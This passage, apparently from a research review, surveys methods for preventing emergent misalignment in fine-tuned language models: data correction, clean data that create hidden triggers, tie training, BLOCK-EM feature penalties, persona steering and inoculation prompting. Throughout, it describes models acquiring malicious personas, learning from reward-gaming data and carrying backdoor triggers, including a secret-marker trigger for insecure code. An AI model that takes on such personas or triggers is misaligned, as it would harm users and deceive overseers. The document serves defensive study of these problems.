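| Correct | 19.5% misaligned | 14.1% misaligned |

With no change, the rate was 28.5%. As in Google DeepMind's experiments, replacing bad answers worked better than removing them, presumably because only a replacement contradicts the broad rule.

Unlike ContextLift, correction also trains the model against the narrow behaviour. Training on both good and bad answers to medical questions makes the model less likely to give bad ones, and its medical advice improved. This helps if the bad advice was an accident, but a developer who wants to keep the narrow behaviour could not use correction.

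Misalignment also fell, to 22.7%, when Epifano kept all the bad medical advice and added careful answers to questions about other subjects, such as bicycles and pets. This reduction was about two-thirds as large as the one from correcting a quarter of the medical answers. A persona reading can explain this result, but the context reading does not, because none of the added examples pairs a medical prompt with an aligned answer.

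The difference between near and distant examples was clearest when Epifano repaired models that were already misaligned. Training briefly on corrected answers to the original medical questions reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%, while the same number of ordinary chat examples reduced it only to 14.9%. So the repair needed medical examples, but not the original prompts. These rates were measured on ordinary questions without cues. Since the corrections cover the medical context, they might also reduce conditional misalignment, but Epifano did not test this.

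### Clean data that create a trigger

Adding clean data can also do harm. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where bad examples had little effect on their own but created a hidden trigger once the researchers added clean ones.

The bad examples showed an assistant gaming the stated criterion for a small task, such as writing a poem, under an inoculation prompt that said only the grading script mattered. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal system prompt. All training sets had 970 examples. After training on bad examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, not much more than the original model's 4.3%. The rate was higher, at 15.7%, when 80% of the examples were clean. It stayed at about 4% under the normal prompt, so a test using only that prompt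 would have missed the increase.

These rates are the highest that each model reached during training, and the models were small. But the same pattern appeared in several very different settings. In one, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model trained on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. In another, an image classifier did not learn to respond to a white patch until the researchers added correctly labelled digits without the patch.

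Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Every bad example contains both the task and the trigger, so the data cannot show which of them goes with the unwanted trait. Training attributes the trait mostly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the trait then stays hidden in conversations that do not involve the task. Clean examples of the same task rule out that attribution and leave the trigger. The model expresses a share of the trait equal to

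*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*_c))

when the trigger appears, where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) changes nothing.

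The similarity of the added data also seemed to matter in the experiment with the inoculation prompt. Misalignment was 9.7% when general instruction data replaced the matched clean examples, and 6.0% when school mathematics replaced them.

Whether clean data increase or reduce the danger therefore depends on whether they include the trigger. Clarke's clean examples show the same task without the trigger, which makes the trigger a stronger predictor of misaligned answers. ContextLift weakens that correlation by adding copies that pair the suspected trigger with an aligned answer. A developer who screens each dataset separately could miss the problem, because neither part of Clarke's mixture is dangerous alone.

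Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, apply contrast to inoculation prompting. They assume that most examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as historical knowledge and dangerous sports advice, and that the developer can identify a small clean subset without the unwanted trait. They trained on the clean examples under varied harmless prompts and kept the inoculation prompt for the rest. When 5% of examples were clean and were repeated until they made up a quarter of training, this method produced the unwanted trait under harmless prompts less often than ordinary inoculation did in all six settings. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three settings with harmful advice. But the method depends on identifying clean examples correctly, since putting mixed examples in the clean subset by mistake made the unwanted trait much more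 common.

To weaken the trigger itself, they also gave clean answers to some of the prompts that carried the inoculation instruction. The unwanted trait declined only in proportion to the share of clean answers, so roughly half of it remained when half the answers were clean. ContextLift worked far better with far fewer examples, probably because its copies contain different requests from the harmful examples. The model can then learn a rule that fits both. If similar prompts receive good and bad answers equally often, no rule separates the two cases, and the model can only imitate the mixture.

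### Ties in preference learning

The methods described so far add examples that each contain a single answer. Developers also train models on preferences, where each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Longer or more flattering answers may be preferred more often than their quality justifies, and the model can learn to favour length or flattery. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem and proposes adding pairs of equally good answers.

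Their theory describes each answer by a list of features, some core and some spurious. Let Δ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, then minimises the average of

−log σ(β · θ·Δ),

where θ is the change in the weights that the model gives to the features, β is a constant and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). As long as θ·Δ stays small, the best θ approximately satisfies

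E[ΔΔᵀ] θ = (2/β) · E[Δ].

Take one core feature and one spurious feature, both scaled so that their squared differences average 1. Let μ_c and μ_s be their average differences and ρ the average product of the two. The spurious feature then gets the weight

θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

This weight is zero only if μ_s = ρμ_c. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that a spurious feature typically gets some weight if it is more common in preferred answers or correlates with a core feature. More data of the same kind does not help, because the formula already gives the weight for unlimited data.

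The exception is important because it covers the case where longer answers win only because better answers tend to be longer. If that relationship is linear, then μ_s = ρμ_c holds and length gets no weight. The theorem applies when length helps predict the winner beyond what the core features already predict. It does not show that preference training rewards every feature that correlates with quality.

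A tie is a pair of answers with the same core features and different spurious ones, and the developer labels one of them the winner at random. If the model scores the first answer higher than the second by *m*, its average loss on the tie is

−½ · [log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*)].

The average loss on a tie is 0.69 when the score difference *m* is 0 and 1.13 when *m* is 2 or −2, so training pushes the two scores together. Because the core features are equal in a tie, training can only do this by reducing the weight on the spurious features. Suppose that a quarter of the data are ties, that the squared spurious differences are five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, and that the spurious features vary equally and independently. The theory then predicts that the spurious weights shrink to at most 37.5% of their former size.

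The researchers tested this by training a language model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but features such as lobby size and the number of employees also predicted the better hotel in the training data.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92.3% correct | 74.0% correct | 64.2% correct |
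| With added ties | 92.4% correct | 82.9% correct | 86.7% correct |

Adding ties did not reduce performance on familiar data, and it helped most where the correlation was reversed. The remaining differences between the columns suggest that the model had not fully learned to ignore the irrelevant features.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and that some ties can increase reliance on spurious features. In a similar hotel task, training on the 500 ties whose answers the model scored most unequally gave 92.1% accuracy under a reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. The researchers controlled which features were spurious in these experiments, and how to build reliable ties from natural preferences remains an open question.

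In principle, no one has to name the spurious feature, because any feature that differs between two equally good answers will lose weight. But someone must judge that the answers are equally good, and when the prompts come from the test domain, that judgment is a test-domain label. If the judge is biased towards confident answers, it may rate a confident wrong answer as equal to a hesitant correct one. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* agreed that ties cannot improve a model beyond what its judge can detect.

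Tie training suits some unwanted personas better than others. It can be used against flattery because two replies that correct a user's arithmetic can be equally accurate and helpful even if only one is full of praise. But a malicious reply to "I'm bored" is worse than a kind one, so the pair can't honestly be labeled a tie. The developer has to label the kind reply as preferred, which is a direct test-domain label.

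## Suppressing the unwanted persona during training

A developer who can guess which persona the fine-tuning data will bring out can act on that persona inside the model instead of writing good answers to everyday questions. Researchers have tried two opposite approaches. One suppresses the persona during training so that the model cannot come to rely on it. The other activates the persona artificially during training and turns it off afterwards, which reduces the pressure to encode it in the weights.

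| Method | Treatment of the persona during training | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK-EM | Penalises stronger use of 20 internal features | A misaligned model, and 44 prompts that reveal its misalignment |
| Subspace projection | Deletes a small part of the internal activity | Descriptions of a reckless speaker and a cautious one |
| Preventive steering | Adds the persona to the internal activity | Answers with and without the trait |
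| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the persona in every prompt | A sentence that names the trait |
| Stratified inoculation | Asks for the persona in most prompts | The same sentence, and a few clean examples |

### Blocking twenty features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, start from a misaligned model, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on bad financial advice. Like Wang's group at OpenAI, they use a sparse autoencoder to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Their search has three steps.

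1. Run both models on 44 prompts that test for general misbehaviour, and list the features whose average activity rose or fell most.
2. Strengthen or weaken each feature artificially. Keep it if the change can make the original model misaligned and the opposite change can repair the misaligned one.
3. Measure how large an effect each remaining feature has before the answers become incoherent, and keep the best 20.

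They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model with an extra penalty. For the features that rose, it is

Σₖ max(0, *z*ₖ − *z*ₖ⁰)²,

where *z*ₖ is the activity of feature *k* in the model being trained and *z*ₖ⁰ its activity in the frozen original on the same token. If the original has an activity of 2 and training raises it to 5, the penalty is 9. If training lowers it to 1, the penalty is zero. For features that fell, the two terms change places. The penalty uses only tokens from the fine-tuning answers, so no everyday prompts enter at this stage.

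After ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data, 40% of answers to a separate set of general prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The penalty acts on layer 20 of 32, so training can still change the later layers in ways that bypass it. Freezing those layers reduced misalignment to 3% and kept coherence near its normal level.

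Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other datasets, including bad legal, health and car advice. Averaged over six domains, the penalty removed 93% of the misalignment. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the bad advice the models were trained to give became only about 4% less frequent. The paper's conference abstract reports a reduction of up to 97%, which matches the best variant, where performance on the narrow task did not drop. Penalising random features did not produce a comparable reduction in misalignment.

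When training continued beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty and with the later layers frozen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on a relapsed model and found new features at layer 20 that could also control misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept the misalignment rate lower. This relapse is expected if, as Soligo and colleagues found, the training loss leads away from the narrow solution. Blocking 20 features removes the easiest way to reach the broad solution, but minimising the loss still pushes the model towards another.

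### Deleting a subspace

Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf needed no misaligned model to find the persona directions in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, since they come from the original model's reading of one answer as the work of a reckless speaker and then of a cautious one. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the persona subspace, the intervention replaces the internal activity *h* with

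*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*.

This deletes the part of *h* in the subspace every time the model processes text during fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, with no misaligned answers in any of 83 groups of test questions. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Deleting the persona part of the weight updates, instead of the activity, also had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

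But the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The score for giving the bad advice in the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had set the acceptable loss at no more than five points. A model fine-tuned on harmless data under the same projection fully kept its performance on its task, but this offers little reassurance because that task did not require bad answers.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model can learn the narrow task without the persona. This may be partly because Nadaf scores the narrow task on the same alignment scale as general misalignment, so anything that improves all answers must lower the narrow score. The projection is also a stronger intervention than BLOCK-EM. BLOCK-EM lets each feature stay as active as it was in the original model, while the projection removes the entire subspace, and perhaps with it the capacity to represent any bad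 character.

I suspect that the choice of directions matters most. Ustaomeroglu and Qu picked features for their effect on general prompts. Nadaf's subspace comes from contrasting reckless with cautious speakers in several domains, and "reckless adviser" nearly describes the narrow task itself, so removing that contrast also removes much of what the model would learn from the fine-tuning data. BLOCK-EM is therefore better evidence on separability, since one method that preserves the narrow task is enough to show that a model can learn it without the broad misalignment. Nadaf's projection is more durable, because its effect survived a second pass through the data.

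### Why pushing the persona away can backfire

Subtracting the persona direction during training, which looks like a milder form of deleting it, can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tried this while training all the weights of two models on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting random directions of the same size did not raise it.

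A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the bad answers come most easily when activity along the persona direction is 5, and that the original model's own activity is 1. Ordinary training raises the model's own activity to 5. If the developer subtracts 4 throughout training, the model must raise its own activity to 9, and it stays at 9 when the subtraction stops. If the developer adds 4 instead, the model's own activity can stay at 1. If the developer adds 6, the model's own activity must fall to −1.

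Adding the persona is preventive steering, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2025. They represent a trait by a persona vector *v*, the average internal activity over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that show its opposite. During fine-tuning, the activity at one layer becomes

*h*′ = *h* + ε*v*,

where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer removes the vector.

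*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using openly malicious answers as training data. Ordinary training gave the model an "evil" score of 91.7 out of 100, and preventive steering lowered it to 33.3. On milder data, steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. The internal measurements fit the toy calculation. Without steering, the training signal pushed activity towards the evil direction. With steering at their usual strength, which was stronger than the data required, the signal pushed activity away from it. After training with steering, the model's own activity along that direction was lower than the original model's, whereas ordinary training had raised it.

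The calculation is incomplete, however. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal along the evil direction and used no steering, the model still scored 89.6. It can evidently acquire the persona without a direct push along that direction.

Steering has side effects that a test of general ability would miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to be sycophantic or to make things up. Strong preventive steering hardly changed the models' general knowledge or coherence, but it only partly suppressed the traits. Scores for making things up stayed between 70% and 95%, and scores for sycophancy between 28% and 76%. Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Steering with the vector for making things up reduced compliance on one benchmark by 39 to 85 points. With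 the sycophancy vector, Llama-3.1-8B complied more often on that benchmark (11.9% instead of 8.2%) and less often on another. Each figure comes from a single run, but a developer who steers against one trait should check others too.

### Asking for the persona

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction during training to ask for the unwanted persona. Wichers and colleagues introduced one version, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently developed another in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Qwen2.5-7B trained with an instruction to speak Spanish later answered in capitalised English 75% of the time when given a neutral instruction to be concise. A model trained with an instruction to use capitals answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation 96% of the time. Each model mostly learned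 the trait that its training instruction had not mentioned.

The usual explanation fits the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, in which training answers are evidence about their writer. When the prompt asks for malice, an obedient assistant might write insecure code as well as a malicious one, so the code is much weaker evidence about who wrote it. Grant and colleagues found that prompts asking for an evil answer made the malicious training data easier for the model to predict, reducing the average loss per token from 3.70 to 3.36. Unrelated prompts slightly increased the loss.

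Tan and colleagues added a single instruction, describing the assistant as malicious and evil, to three training datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on tasks, and odd preferences in art and music. It greatly reduced GPT-4.1's broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction. The instruction's meaning was crucial, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked but a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed. Drake and Eberstadt also found that this method, called inoculation, cut misalignment after training on insecure code from 4.75% to 0.0%. The work on conditional misalignment showed that much of what inoculation suppresses can return when a later prompt resembles the instruction.

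The method depends on the model's ability to show the unwanted trait when asked. A safety-trained model may refuse to write hate speech whatever the prompt says, so the instruction doesn't elicit the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with a low-rank adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. They keep this adapter attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the task, then remove it. This suppressed hate speech where a prompt had failed, and it prevented a model from learning a cipher that no prompt could have made it use. Averaged over nine tests, the adapters had the best observed balance between wanted and unwanted traits, but the results were too uncertain to show how much they improved on prompts or steering.

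Riché and colleagues also criticise the standard test, in which the model should learn bad medical advice and nothing else. A method that prevents *all* generalisation does well on this test, but developers usually want good behaviour to generalise. When the researchers required one trait to generalise and another not to, a KL penalty was the weakest method overall. Earlier experiments with good results for KL penalties may therefore overstate how useful they are in ordinary fine-tuning.

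The stratified variant by Dymkiewicz and colleagues leaves the instruction off a few clean examples and repeats those examples often. To test whether repetition alone explained its advantage over ordinary inoculation, the researchers trained a comparison model on the same examples, repeated equally often, but with the instruction on all of them. The stratified version still suppressed the unwanted trait better and kept more of the wanted one. Repetition helped even when only 1% of the examples were clean.

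Mistakenly adding the inoculation instruction to a clean example did far less damage than leaving it off a bad one, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example. Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced these mistakes at random, but a real classifier might consistently overlook the subtlest cases.

### Where the knowledge comes from

None of these methods trains the model on good answers to everyday questions. They still rely on test-domain labels, however, if the developer used such labels to identify the persona or choose the settings.

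BLOCK-EM also relies on judgements of answers outside the fine-tuning domain, because finding its 20 features requires a judge model to score answers to 44 general prompts. The final test used different prompts of the same broad kind, and the method worked somewhat better on the 44 than on the rest. However, the developer only has to find the features once per model, since those found with financial data also worked for law and health. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published the features they found.

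Preventive steering usually needs a judge as well, to check that the example answers show the trait. Nadaf's subspace comes closer to avoiding labels, because no one has to judge whether an answer is good. The developer contributes knowledge only by choosing "reckless" and "cautious" as descriptions of the speaker.

An inoculation instruction appears to need even less, but the effect of its wording is hard to predict. Tan and colleagues found that instructions with the word "malicious" almost eliminated misalignment, while one that said only "evil" was much less effective. They measured this by judging answers to general questions. A developer who tries several wordings and keeps the best by that measure has used test-domain labels to choose a setting, much as researchers did when they tuned the penalty weight of IRM.

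Grant and colleagues show one way to choose the strength without such labels. They rewrote the malicious training answers in capital letters and looked for settings at which the model still learned roughly half of the capitalisation. This measures how much a defence damages a harmless habit, not how well it suppresses the persona. The damage was large even at the settings they chose, where the models wrote about 51% to 55% of their text in capitals, compared with 99% without a defence. Stronger settings blocked the evil persona almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals.

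### Does blocking a persona show that it was spurious?

These successes give only limited support to the spurious-correlation view, because blocking a direction known to produce bad behaviour should help regardless of why training strengthened it. The same methods worked for both Grant and Tan, though their training data differed. Grant's training answers were openly malicious, so the model was taught malice directly, not as something that happened to accompany another trait. In Tan's demonstration, every answer had two traits, one of which was being in Spanish.

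BLOCK-EM's success in keeping the narrow task supports the spurious-correlation view more directly. If a feature is spurious, the model should be able to do the training task almost as well without it, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found only a modest increase in training loss. The control with random features also rules out the possibility that any penalty of this kind would have worked.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona acts as a shortcut. They measured how much the persona direction helps a model predict the answers in four datasets. Ranked by this measure, the datasets fell in the same order as when ranked by how much misalignment they caused, though two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. They also found that Qwen2.5-32B picked up the persona from insecure code when they trained a low-rank adapter (3.4% misaligned answers) but hardly at all when they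 trained every weight (0.3%). Their explanation is that a model with limited room to change takes the shortcut, while one with more room can learn the code directly.

That explanation also predicts when removal will fail. If the persona is only a shortcut to the task, as it seems to be for insecure code, the model can still learn the task without it. With openly harmful medical advice, the persona may be part of what the model is learning, and suppressing it made matters worse. The persona may therefore be spurious in some datasets but not in others, even for the same model.

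### Personas that nobody expected

All these methods target a persona that someone has named or already seen, so they might not stop an unexpected one. Grant's experiments partly support this concern. Steering with a sycophancy vector left 95% of the evil score in place, hardly better than steering with a random vector. However, a strong evil vector reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. Inoculation with sycophancy prompts was an unpredictable defence against evil, with evil scores from 12 to 84 depending on the wording.

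Broad instructions can protect against some effects the developer didn't foresee. No one would expect training on a list of unpopular tastes in music to make a model malicious, but it did, and the same instruction about malice protected against it. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a secret marker. An instruction that mentioned an unusual behaviour after an unusual token, without specifying the behaviour or the token, prevented the marker from causing broad misalignment. An instruction that mentioned unusual behaviour but no token was much less effective. So the instruction can be vague about the details as long as it describes the general form of the problem correctly.

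A developer can also check a list of suspected traits before training. Grant and colleagues measured whether the training signal in the original model pointed towards each persona vector, and how that changed when they added a vector. They used this to predict, correctly, that adding the evil vector would help against sycophancy but that adding the sycophancy vector would not help against evil. The check takes little compute because it needs no fine-tuning, but it failed in some cases. On Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for making things up changed strongly, yet steering barely reduced the behaviour.

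Any list of unwanted traits has gaps. It would probably include malice, flattery and recklessness, which researchers have already seen, but it would be less likely to include a refusal to believe that the year is 2026. Google DeepMind's team traced that trait to thousands of ordinary-looking answers. To block it with BLOCK-EM, the team would first have had to train a model that showed the trait, and then ask that model about the date.
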